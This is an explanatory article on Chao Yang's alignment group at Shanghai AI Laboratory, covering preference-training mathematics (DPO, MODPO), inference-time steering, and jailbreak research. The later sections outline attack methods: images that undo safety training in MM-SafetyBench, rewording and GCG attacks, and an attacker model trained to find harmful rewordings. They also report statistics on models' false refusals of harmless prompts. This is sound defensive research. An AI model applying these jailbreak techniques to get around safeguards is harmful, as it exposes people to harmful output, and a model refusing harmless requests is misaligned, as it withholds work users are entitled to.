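# Chao Yang's alignment research group at Shanghai AI Laboratory

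## The group and the idea behind its methods

Chao Yang is a research scientist at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where he leads a group that works on the safety of large language models. These models write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. A model that has learned only to continue text from the internet will answer a request for a poison as readily as a request for a recipe, so developers train it further to behave as people want. This further training is called alignment. In the group's papers, it relies mostly on human judgement, with people reading two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one.

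The group's alignment papers start in 2023 with a method for training models on several kinds of preference at once. In 2024 its researchers turned to steering trained models as they generate text. They have also developed attacks on safety-trained models and defences against such attacks. Tsinghua University's author list for *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper on the principle that AI safety and capability should advance at the same rate, begins with Yang.

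### The researchers

Yang came to language models from robotics. He received his doctorate from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2022, under Fuchun Sun and Huaping Liu. The papers on his CV from those years deal with touch sensors, robotic grasping and imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task from demonstrations. Two of them, from 2021, apply adversarial learning to robots, training a system against an opponent that looks for its weak points. In 2025 he applied the same approach to language models.

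Yang became a postdoctoral researcher at the laboratory in April 2022, under Professor Yu Qiao, and has since finished the fellowship. On his homepage, he calls his team the "Fundamental Large Model Safety & Decision Intelligence research group". The page doesn't list the team's members, so outsiders have to infer who they are from the group's papers.

Among the senior people, Qiao supervised Yang's fellowship and lists the laboratory as an affiliation on papers. Jing Shao, a research scientist at the laboratory, has a doctorate from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and also supervises doctoral students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Yang's CV names Shao as a co-worker, but her own page advertises for researchers and interns to work on the safety, robustness and explainability of AI systems, so she looks more like a colleague with her own programme than a member of Yang's team. Chaochao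 Lu, also a researcher at the laboratory, co-wrote the AI-45° paper.

Four younger researchers did much of the work. The best known outside the laboratory is probably Zhanhui Zhou, first author of several of the main papers, who has since left. Zhou's CV (2025) lists engineering degrees from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Michigan, and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, begun in 2025. After the move, Zhou took up a new subject, diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. Zhou, Chen and Tong (2026) released open-source software for these models in *dLLM*. Neither of Zhou's coauthors on that paper is from Yang's group.

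The other three still publish with Yang. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, August 2026), which presents a faster way of generating text, lists Zhixuan Liu and Zhichen Dong under both Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the laboratory, and Yuanfu Wang and Yang under the laboratory alone. Wang was previously a master's student at Shanghai Jiao Tong, according to Underline's speaker profile, *Yuanfu Wang*. Dong has also published without Yang. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists Dong's affiliations as Shanghai Jiao Tong and the technology company Alibaba.

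The senior co-authors on the group's papers changed between 2023 and 2025. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the paper on several preferences, has seven authors, including Shao and, in last place, Qiao. Computer scientists usually list the most senior person last. (This Liu is Jie Liu, not Zhixuan.) Qiao is also last on *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which uses small models to steer large ones, but Shao is not listed. By 2025 Qiao no longer appears and Lu does. Lu is last, after Yang, on *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Lu is also an author of *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where only three of the sixteen authors, Yuanfu Wang, Yang and Lu, come from the laboratory. Yang's fellowship under Qiao ended around the time of the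 change from Qiao to Lu, which may fully explain it.

Yang's name is on all of these papers, but Zhou proposed the idea for weak-to-strong search, according to the contribution statement at the end of *Weak-to-Strong Search*. Zhou also led the project, wrote the code, designed the experiments and wrote the paper. Zhixuan Liu helped run many of the ablation studies, in which researchers vary one part of a method to see how much it matters. Everyone else, including Yang and Qiao, gave feedback. The statement covers only this paper, and Yang may have done more on others. He was a corresponding author on the 2023 paper, for instance.

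### From comparisons to a reward

Shared mathematics connects the group's papers more firmly than shared authors do. The group took most of this mathematics from work on reinforcement learning and from a method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023.

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A model writes two answers to a prompt x, and a person marks one as better. To turn such choices into something a computer can maximise, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer y a hidden score r(x,y), the reward, and makes the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depend on the gap between the two scores:

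P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x,A) − r(x,B) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it. This fact will be very useful below.

The model simplifies by treating everyone's choices as based on a single score, so it averages over labellers who disagree about what makes an answer good. Zhou and colleagues criticized this in 2023 and, for that reason, trained on several preferences separately.

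Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x,y). They train it to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer in a comparison and y_l is the rejected one. Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

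Left alone, the second step goes wrong. The reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and a language model under enough pressure will drift towards odd texts that score well and read badly, or towards giving much the same answer every time. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the reference model, the model as it stood before this training. With π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, the aim becomes:

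maximise the average of r(x,y), minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one model's probabilities have moved from another's. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over answers that the new model π writes, and it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. If only two answers are possible, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50% while the new model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37, using natural logarithms as throughout this section. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

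This problem has an exact solution, which Zhou and colleagues in *Weak-to-Strong Search* call well known. The best possible model, π*, takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing the objective above in terms of π* shows why π* is optimal. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second subtracts a penalty that is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

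The formula also shows that a smaller β makes the best model favor the higher-reward answer more strongly. If the first of the same two equally likely answers has a reward one point higher, the best model gives it a probability of 73% with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1.

### Doing without the reward model

Take logarithms of the solution, rearrange, and the reward stands alone on the left:

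r(x,y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Read in this direction, the equation lets us calculate a reward for any answer using two language models, one tuned and one not. But it also contains Z(x), which is impractical to compute because it is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 possible answers that are 100 tokens long.

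But Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Two answers to the same prompt share it, so it drops out of the gap between their rewards, just as the 100 did:

r(x,A) − r(x,B) = β log[ π*(A|x)/π_ref(A|x) ] − β log[ π*(B|x)/π_ref(B|x) ]

And the gap is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the reward model's training loss, with the language model π_θ that is still in training in the place of π*. They called the result Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

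loss = −log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] ), averaged over the comparisons

Training needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. For each comparison, the computer calculates four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model, and adjusts π_θ to favor the winner over the loser more than the reference model does. The adjustment is strongest for pairs that π_θ still ranks in the wrong order. The Shanghai researchers were attracted to this method because it takes much less compute than RLHF and is much more stable.

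DPO has drawbacks of its own. In its plain form, it trains on a fixed collection of answers, so it gets no feedback on new mistakes the model makes as training changes it. The loss also depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

### The log-probability difference as a score

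Once training is over, the two models can still serve as a judge. For any answer, take its log-probability under the tuned model and subtract its log-probability under the untuned one. Apart from β and the shared Z(x), the difference is the reward. Here are two answers to one prompt, with invented numbers:

| | Log-probability, tuned model | Log-probability, untuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
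| Answer A | −12 | −15 | 3 |
| Answer B | −10 | −11 | 1 |

The tuned model is about seven times as likely to write B as A (e² ≈ 7.4). A still has the higher reward, because tuning made A about twenty times as probable as it had been (e³) and B less than three times as probable (e¹). With β = 1, the rewards differ by 2, so the Bradley-Terry model gives an 88% chance that people prefer A. This comparison adds 0.13 to the DPO loss if the labellers chose A, and 2.13 if they chose B.

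The method can pass over the answer that the tuned model would give more often, because a text's probability depends on many things besides its quality. Short answers and stock phrases, for example, are probable under almost any model. Subtracting the untuned model's log-probability from the tuned model's removes most of those other influences and leaves what the preference training changed.

The score can also be computed for a partial answer, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the difference is a sum over tokens too. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scores only complete answers. Zhou and colleagues used the ability to score partial answers to build weak-to-strong search, while multi-objective DPO, the 2023 method, keeps the log-ratios inside a training loss and adds rewards for other goals. The group was still working with a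 related difference in 2026. Contrastive decoding favours tokens to which a strong "expert" model gives much more probability than a weak "amateur" model does, and Liu and colleagues made it 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast on average in their main tests, on models of about eight billion parameters. The derivation above does not apply to contrastive decoding, because the expert and amateur are not the same model before and after preference training.

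The score has limits even for a properly matched pair. Rewards for answers to different prompts are not comparable, because Z(x) no longer cancels. The equation is exact only if the tuned model is the best possible one for some reward, and actual training only gets close to that. The algebra also doesn't guarantee that the reward is a good one. If labellers preferred flattering answers, the tuned model will have learned that preference, and the difference will be high for flattering answers.

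## 2023 to 2024: training for several preferences and steering without retraining

When labellers disagree, a single averaged reward may suit none of them. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a blunt answer to a medical question and 40% prefer a cautious one. The Bradley-Terry model fits these votes best with a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of the blunt answer, a mild preference that neither group holds.

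The usual way to train for several preferences was multi-objective RLHF. Developers collect separate judgements of qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, train a reward model on each set, and combine the rewards in a weighted sum. A developer who cares mostly about safety might give harmlessness a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model on the weighted sum, with a separate run for each choice of weights. The goal is a Pareto front, a set of models that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. In October 2023 Zhou and colleagues published multi-objective DPO, or MODPO, which aims to produce the same models without reinforcement learning.

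### The MODPO loss

Take two objectives with rewards r₁ and r₂, and weights a and b that add up to 1. The best model for the weighted sum obeys the equation from the previous section, with the sum in place of the single reward:

a × r₁(x,y) + b × r₂(x,y) = β log[ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Solving for r₁ gives:

r₁(x,y) = (β/a) log[ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] − (b/a) r₂(x,y) + (β/a) log Z(x)

Now suppose we have comparisons for the first objective. People's choices depend on the gap in r₁ between two answers, and Z(x) drops out of that gap, as it does in DPO. Write G for the log-ratio gap, log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]. The loss is then:

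loss = −log σ( (β/a) G − (b/a) [ r₂(x,y_w) − r₂(x,y_l) ] ), averaged over the comparisons

This loss changes the DPO loss in two ways. It divides β by the weight of the objective that the comparisons measure, and it subtracts a margin that accounts for the other objective. A reward model trained beforehand supplies r₂. With more objectives, the margin is the weighted sum of all the other reward differences. The change adds two lines of code to DPO.

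With β = 0.1, equal weights and G = 3, the number inside σ is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44 if the two answers score the same on the second objective. If the preferred answer scores 1 lower on that objective, the number rises to 1.6 and the loss falls to 0.18. If it scores 1 higher, the number is −0.4 and the loss is 0.91. Training pushes about 3.6 times as hard for the preferred answer when it scores 1 higher as when it scores 1 lower. This makes sense because an answer that people found more helpful and is also safer should have a bigger lead than one that is more helpful but more dangerous.

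The method needs at least one set of comparisons, but Zhou and colleagues show that the labels can be random. Random labels favour neither answer, so only the margin steers the model.

### How MODPO did against RLHF

The safety test used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a Peking University dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Its prompts try to draw out harmful answers. Zhou and colleagues started from a reproduction of Stanford's Alpaca 7B and chose six weightings, from all harmlessness to all helpfulness. They first trained a DPO model on the harmlessness comparisons and used its log-probability difference from Alpaca as r₂. Then they ran MODPO on the helpfulness comparisons. (With no weight on helpfulness, the loss would divide by zero, but the harmlessness model already covers that case.)

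To make evaluation reliable, they used two existing reward models to relabel the data and later score the trained models. MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF, under both a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) and a stronger one (β = 0.5). MODPO was generally better on helpfulness, while RLHF was slightly better on harmlessness. They guess that this is because reinforcement learning easily learns to refuse, which is the trivial way to be harmless. MODPO also beat two simpler uses of DPO: averaging the weights of two models, each trained on one objective, and training on both datasets at once with weighted losses. In another run with the original human labels, where GPT-4 judged harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, MODPO again had the better front.

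In the other test, models used reference passages to write long answers to questions. The researchers paired overall human preference with relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. MODPO beat RLHF in all three pairings, and also with three objectives at once. But the reward models used in training also did the scoring, so the result shows that MODPO is better at raising those rewards, not necessarily at writing answers people like. When accuracy or completeness had most of the weight, models sometimes copied passages straight from the source, which avoids errors and omissions but is a poor way to answer a question.

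The reduction in compute is clearer. Training one model for the safety test took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with multi-objective RLHF. Training one for long answers took 9.4 and 34.0 GPU hours, respectively.

The limits that Zhou and colleagues list for their work include its reliance on automatic judges and its use of a weighted sum. In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) offers an alternative that maximises one objective while keeping the others above set minimums. This better suits a developer who insists on a minimum level of safety, although someone still has to choose that level.

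### From many models to one

MODPO reduced the compute needed to train each model, but it still needs a new model for every trade-off, and later researchers' objections are mostly about this. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) credits MODPO with avoiding the instability and heavy compute of reinforcement learning, but lists the need for several specialised models as a drawback of existing methods. *AMoPO* (2025) includes MODPO among methods that need extra reward or reference models, and uses a single language model instead.

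Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, tested MODPO directly. They trained a Llama 3 model for helpfulness and harmlessness together, then measured how often it responded safely to harmful requests and how often a judge preferred its answers to ordinary ones:

| Method | Harmless (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
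|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2 | 71.1 |
| MODPO | 69.4 | 75.0 |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0 | 69.1 |
| MORA | 96.5 | 79.1 |

MODPO beat plain DPO on both helpfulness and safety. Only MORA, the method Huang and colleagues propose, was more helpful, but MODPO was far behind on safety. MO-ODPO is an online method in which the model under training writes new answers, reward models compare them, and the model is trained on the results with DPO, whereas MODPO uses only a fixed dataset.

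MORA changes the training data. Huang and colleagues found that a model has little room to be both safe and helpful when a prompt is plainly harmful, and that sampling 64 answers instead of 16 doesn't help. So they rewrote such prompts to mix in other intentions and trained on the rewritten prompts. Some of MORA's lead therefore comes from better prompts, which MODPO could in principle use too. The table also includes only one model per method, so it doesn't show how good MODPO's other trade-offs are.

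The newer approach, training one model that takes the desired weights in its prompt, has its own problems. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) call MO-ODPO the best current method but find that the rewards of its answers overlap heavily across different weights, so a user who asks for much more caution may get nearly the same answer. Their method adds a loss term that rewards the model for giving distinguishable answers under different weights.

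Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, returned to reinforcement learning. Their model, based on Llama 2 7B, receives instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, an algorithm keeps shifting the mix towards the preference weightings on which the model currently does worst. On BeaverTails this took 8.95 GPU hours, against 101.94 for eleven separate RLHF runs, and the single model matched or beat the separate ones. The comparison did not include MODPO. At the 4.0 hours per model that Zhou and colleagues reported, eleven MODPO models would take 44 hours on the same type of GPU. The set-ups differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that MODPO no longer needs less compute when developers want a whole range of trade-offs, because one reinforcement learning run can cover them all.

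### Weak-to-strong search

Training a very large model even once is expensive, and outsiders often can't train a closed model at all. In May 2024 Zhou and colleagues published weak-to-strong search, which uses a small tuned model and its untuned version to choose among a large model's drafts without changing the large model.

The procedure, chunk-level beam search, has three settings: the number of drafts W, the number of continuations K and the chunk length L.

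1. Start with W empty drafts.
2. Have the large model write K continuations of each draft, each L tokens long.
3. Score each of the W × K extended drafts from its beginning, by the log-probability difference between the two small models.
4. Keep the W drafts with the highest scores and drop the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all the remaining drafts are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

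Suppose W and K are both 2. The continuations of draft A score 3.1 and 0.8, and those of draft B score 2.4 and 1.9. The search keeps the two highest-scoring continuations, at 3.1 and 2.4. If both continuations of A had scored above 2.4, the search would have kept both and dropped B permanently.

With W = 1 and chunks as long as a whole answer, the search becomes best-of-N sampling, in which the large model writes N full answers and the small models pick one. Shorter chunks let the search drop bad drafts early. Because the large model writes every chunk, the text stays close to what that model would have written on its own, which serves the same purpose as the KL penalty.

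Dropping drafts early is only sensible if a good score halfway predicts a good answer at the end. It does, at least in theory. The probability of a draft is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete answers that begin with it. Putting the formula for the best model into this sum gives:

β log[ π*(draft|x)/π_ref(draft|x) ] = β log E[ exp( r(x, complete answer)/β ) ] − β log Z(x)

E is the average over the ways the untuned model might finish the draft. Z(x) is the same for every draft, so ranking drafts by score ranks them by a kind of average of their final rewards that gives more weight to higher rewards. With β = 1, a draft that leads to a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise counts as 1.43, so it ranks above a draft that always leads to 1. Zhou and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating each token as a move in a game, following work by Rafailov and colleagues. In practice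 the prediction is only approximate, because the large model finishes the drafts, not the small untuned one.

Weak-to-strong search doesn't require the large and small models to share a vocabulary. The small models only score text, so a program can turn the large model's tokens into ordinary text and split it again into the small models' tokens. Emulated fine-tuning, an older method, adds the small models' log-probability difference to the large model's own scores for each possible next token, so it works only if all three models share a vocabulary. Weak-to-strong search also works on closed models because it doesn't need the large model's probabilities.

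### Results with small guides

In the first tests, a pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters steered models with up to 8 billion. On summaries of Reddit posts, the search beat the other steering methods and nearly matched direct fine-tuning of the large models. When the task was to write positive film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better than the search where it was applicable, but only with the best of five settings, and the search had no comparable tuning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing single words, such as replacing "hate" with "love", is enough for this task.

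The harder test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own, and the score is the share of wins, adjusted for length. Here are the win rates in per cent with Zephyr 7B and its untuned version as guides:

| Large model | Unsteered | Best-of-N | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
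| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 |

On their own, the tuned Zephyr model wins only 13.2% of the time and the tuned model in another pair, Tulu 2, wins 9.5%. Both pairs still improved much stronger models, so a model can evidently help choose between answers that it couldn't have written.

But much of the gain comes from having several answers to choose from. Best-of-N, which used the same small models and the same number of samples, accounts for 2.2 of the 3.5 points for Llama-3-70B. It accounts for almost all of the gain for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, probably because the researchers used chunks of 100 tokens to send text back to the company's servers less often. The search mattered more with the Tulu pair. On Llama-3-8B, best-of-N with Tulu did slightly worse than no steering (22.4%), while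 the search reached 26.0%.

### Integrated Value Guidance

Four months later, *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) changed both how the large model generates chunks and how the search ranks them.

For single tokens, the method uses the log-probability difference, much as emulated fine-tuning does. If two tokens are equally likely under the large model, and preference training doubled the first one's probability in the small model but left the second's unchanged, the large model picks the first 67% of the time at a steering strength of 1. For chunks, the method uses a separately trained scorer, a network that reads an unfinished answer and predicts the reward of the finished one. During training, the scorer predicts the known reward of a complete answer after every token, and is adjusted to reduce the squared error.

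Liu and colleagues chose this split after trying each signal in each role. The scorer was better at ranking chunks, and the log-probability difference was better at adjusting tokens. Adjusting tokens with the scorer could make the output much worse. Mistral-7B's average score from an independent reward model fell from 2.05 to −8.01. They have no theory to explain this. Perhaps the scorer inaccurately scores the thousands of odd next tokens it has to compare because it was trained only on the beginnings of sensible answers.

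On AlpacaEval 2.0, with Tulu as the small pair, the full method raised Mistral-7B from 19.51% to 26.51% and Mixtral, a larger model from the same company, from 25.58% to 33.75%. The win rates also show how much each part contributes:

| Large model | Unsteered | Search with log-probability difference | Search with trained scorer | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10.04 | 11.96 | 13.76 | 16.46 |
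| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 16.93 | 18.57 | 19.32 | 20.72 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.51 | 22.77 | 27.50 | 26.51 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 25.58 | 28.62 | 32.49 | 33.75 |

The column for search with the log-probability difference shows the results for weak-to-strong search. Replacing that difference with the trained scorer improved every model's results, but adding the token step made Mistral-7B's slightly worse. The comparison is a little unfair to weak-to-strong search, because the scorer was trained using a reward model built on the newer Llama 3. In a second experiment, both signals came from Llama-2-7B and the same preference data. The scorer still did better on all four models, but this time the token step made results worse for both Mistral-7B and Mixtral.

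The token step also takes more computation than the chunk step, because both small models must process every token, while the scorer runs only once per chunk. All models in the token step must share the same vocabulary. Liu and colleagues concede that chunk-level search alone may be more efficient in practice, and their results support this.

All the large models in these tests date from 2023 or 2024, so the tests don't measure how much a 7-billion-parameter guide could improve the far stronger models of 2026.

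### Steering since 2024

Research on steering frozen models has continued, and some of it is relevant to weaknesses in the Shanghai methods. Zhou and colleagues warned that strong steering can lead to over-optimisation, producing text that scores well but that people don't like. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), which describes a related method based on token rewards, reports that keeping more drafts in a beam search doesn't always improve the answers, and compares this to over-optimisation.

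*Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) makes a more basic criticism of steering methods that act only on a model's output, namely that the steered model inherits whatever values its guides have. This applies to weak-to-strong search too, because the small pair's preferences determine which drafts are kept. The paper instead proposes a separate value module that feeds extra tokens into the frozen model, which attends to them as it writes.

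*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) makes the need for a shared vocabulary less of an obstacle by mixing the next-token scores of models with different vocabularies, so that a safety-trained model can guide one without such training. The steered model refused 79.6% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, but also 22.3% of the harmless requests in a set designed to provoke false refusals. The fastest version still takes about twice as long as ordinary generation and gets about 80% of the safety gain. The full version, which uses three beams and a language model as judge, takes about five times as long as ordinary generation.

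As with best-of-N in 2024, a good part of the benefit comes from having several drafts. On Llama-3.1-8B, beam search and the guide's safety training each contributed roughly half of the gain. Steering is also less effective with a weaker guide. A steered Qwen model scored 98.2% on HarmBench with a 7-billion-parameter guide, but 80.2% with a half-billion-parameter one.

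## 2024 to 2025: jailbreak tests, adversarial training and signs of planning

Preference training and steering improve a model's answers to ordinary requests, but safety also depends on how it responds when someone tries to get a harmful answer. Researchers call an input that succeeds a jailbreak. They measure a model's weakness by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

Early in 2024 the group published a survey, *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which sorts defences into three layers. The innermost is training, which includes RLHF, DPO and the group's MODPO. The middle layer guides a trained model as it writes, for instance by giving it standing instructions to behave safely or changing which tokens it picks. Weak-to-strong search, which came out three months later, would belong in this layer. The outermost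 layer filters the model's inputs and outputs, using fixed rules or a trained classifier.

Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it without the two outer layers, so only the innermost layer stays with the model. In *Emulated Disalignment* (2024), Zhou and colleagues warned that openly releasing safety-trained models can itself create a risk.

Dong and colleagues also list 13 public sets of test prompts and several ways to decide whether an attack has worked. People, a language model or a trained classifier can judge the answers, or a program can search them for standard refusal phrases, though this misses refusals worded differently. The field had no agreed standard, so success rates from different papers were hard to compare. Many attacks followed fixed patterns, which developers could patch without making the model safer in general. Defences also made models refuse harmless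 questions that looked dangerous.

### Models that read images

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) showed in *MM-SafetyBench* that a picture can undo much of a language model's safety training. (Yang was a corresponding author and Qiao was the last author.) LLaVA-1.5, then a leading open model, usually refused harmful questions when the accompanying picture was unrelated, but answered far more often when the picture showed the subject of the question. Liu and colleagues suspect this happens because developers usually train the link between a model's image reader and its language model on data without safety examples.

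The benchmark has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, from fraud and hate speech to legal and health advice. Each question comes with three related images, for a total of 5,040 question-image pairs. Averaged across the scenarios, attacks on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 succeeded 41.01% of the time with text alone and 72.14% with the most effective type of image. The 13-billion-parameter version did no better, at 44.55% and 72.91%.

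These averages understate the effect of the images. In the five scenarios on politics, law, finance and health, an answer counts as unsafe if the model offers an opinion or leaves out a disclaimer. The smaller LLaVA already gave unsafe answers to 79% to 95% of these prompts without any image. In the other eight scenarios, which ask for plainly harmful content, adding images raised the average from 11% to 56%.

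Some of the 12 models in the test looked safe only because they misread the image or described it instead of answering. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted explicit refusals. No model combined few harmful answers with many refusals. Adding one sentence that told the model to refuse harmful questions cut the attack success rate against LLaVA from 77.33% to 15.68% on a tenth of the benchmark. It helped the other models less, probably because they were worse at following instructions. Every question in the benchmark calls for a refusal or a disclaimer, so the result doesn't show how often the added sentence would make models refuse harmless questions.

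Newer benchmarks make finer distinctions. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) label each test by how severe the harm is and how well the text and the image hide it. They tested 17 models and scored how reliable each answer was separately from how dangerous it was.

### Adversarial Preference Learning

The fixed dataset in ordinary DPO leaves out many wordings of harmful requests. In Adversarial Preference Learning (APL), published in May 2025, a second model looks for such wordings while the first trains to resist them. Wang and colleagues write the aim as:

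maximise over θ the average over prompts x of: min over x′ in A(x) of [ average of r(x′,y) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

θ stands for the weights of the defender, the model being trained, and A(x) is a set of rewordings of the prompt x. The expression in square brackets is the usual RLHF objective, applied to a reworded prompt x′. The minimum picks the rewording on which the defender does worst, and training improves the defender's result on it. Researchers in image recognition use a similar formula to train classifiers on the most damaging small changes to a picture.

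Nobody can search every rewording, so a second language model, the attacker, proposes a few. Both models start as copies of the reference model and go through 30 rounds of the following loop:

1. Draw 1,024 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF harmlessness data, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.
2. Have the attacker write eight rewordings of each prompt.
3. Score each rewording by how far it tilts the defender towards the rejected answer.
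4. Train the attacker with DPO, treating the highest-scoring rewording as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser.
5. Train the defender with DPO to favour the preferred answer even after the highest-scoring rewording.

With y_w and y_l again for the preferred and rejected answers, the score in step 3 is:

R(x′) = log[ π_def(y_l|x′) / π_def(y_w|x′) ] − α log[ π_ref(y_l|x′) / π_ref(y_w|x′) ]

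The first term measures how much more probable the bad answer is than the good one under the defender. The second subtracts a fraction α of the same measure for the reference model. Suppose that, for one rewording, the defender assigns log-probabilities of −23 to the bad answer and −21 to the good one, while the reference model assigns −24 and −21. With α = 0.2, the score is −2 + 0.6 = −1.4. If another rewording raises the defender's log-probability for the bad answer to −20 and leaves the rest unchanged, the score is 1.6, and training makes the attacker more likely to produce similar rewordings.

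With this score, the defender doesn't have to write an answer and no outside classifier has to judge whether it is harmful, because the dataset already records which of the two answers is worse. An attacker that trains against a classifier can also learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes instead of the defender's. But the score covers only two ready-made answers. A reworded prompt can make the bad answer more probable relative to the good one even when the defender would write neither on its own. The method also assumes that the preferred answer is still better after the prompt has changed.

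Wang and colleagues tested APL on two models, using four kinds of attack from HarmBench. All figures are percentages, and lower is better:

| | Mistral-7B before | DPO | APL | Llama-3-8B before | DPO | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 56.25 | 32.50 | 11.25 | 7.50 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Reworded requests | 46.25 | 33.00 | 16.00 | 14.00 | 11.75 | 11.00 |
| Reworded, with examples | 43.75 | 33.75 | 23.75 | 17.50 | 15.00 | 6.25 |
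| Automated search (GCG) | 67.50 | 58.75 | 41.25 | 16.25 | 16.25 | 13.75 |
| Unsafe answers | 5.88 | 2.12 | 0.43 | 1.95 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Reported false refusals | 20.00 | 29.33 | 40.89 | 44.00 | 45.56 | 45.56 |

The improvement on Mistral is large. The success rate of direct requests fell by 80%. The "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract matches the smaller drop for reworded requests. But GCG, the strongest attack on Mistral, still worked two times in five. On Llama-3, which was much safer to begin with, APL clearly beat DPO against only one of the four attacks.

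Training the attacker matters most. When Wang and colleagues kept the attacker fixed, direct requests succeeded 31.25% of the time and GCG attacks 55.00%, little better than with plain DPO. When they used a reward model as judge instead of the group's score, which is based on the defender's probabilities, the rates were 22.50% and 48.75%, so the group's score also helped.

The effect on false refusals is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues list false refusals as a limitation and describe their measure as the refusal rate on 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from XSTest. Yet 40.89% of 250 is not a whole number, and nor are most of the other figures in that row. They do fit a total of 450, the size of the full XSTest set, which includes 200 prompts that a model should refuse. If the count covered all 450, a perfect model would score 44%, and the rise from 20.00% to 40.89% would include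 many correct refusals. False refusals may well have increased, since nothing in the loop rewards a helpful answer to a harmless question, but the table doesn't show by how much. Wang and colleagues used plain DPO, and MODPO's margin would be one way to add helpfulness to the defender's loss.

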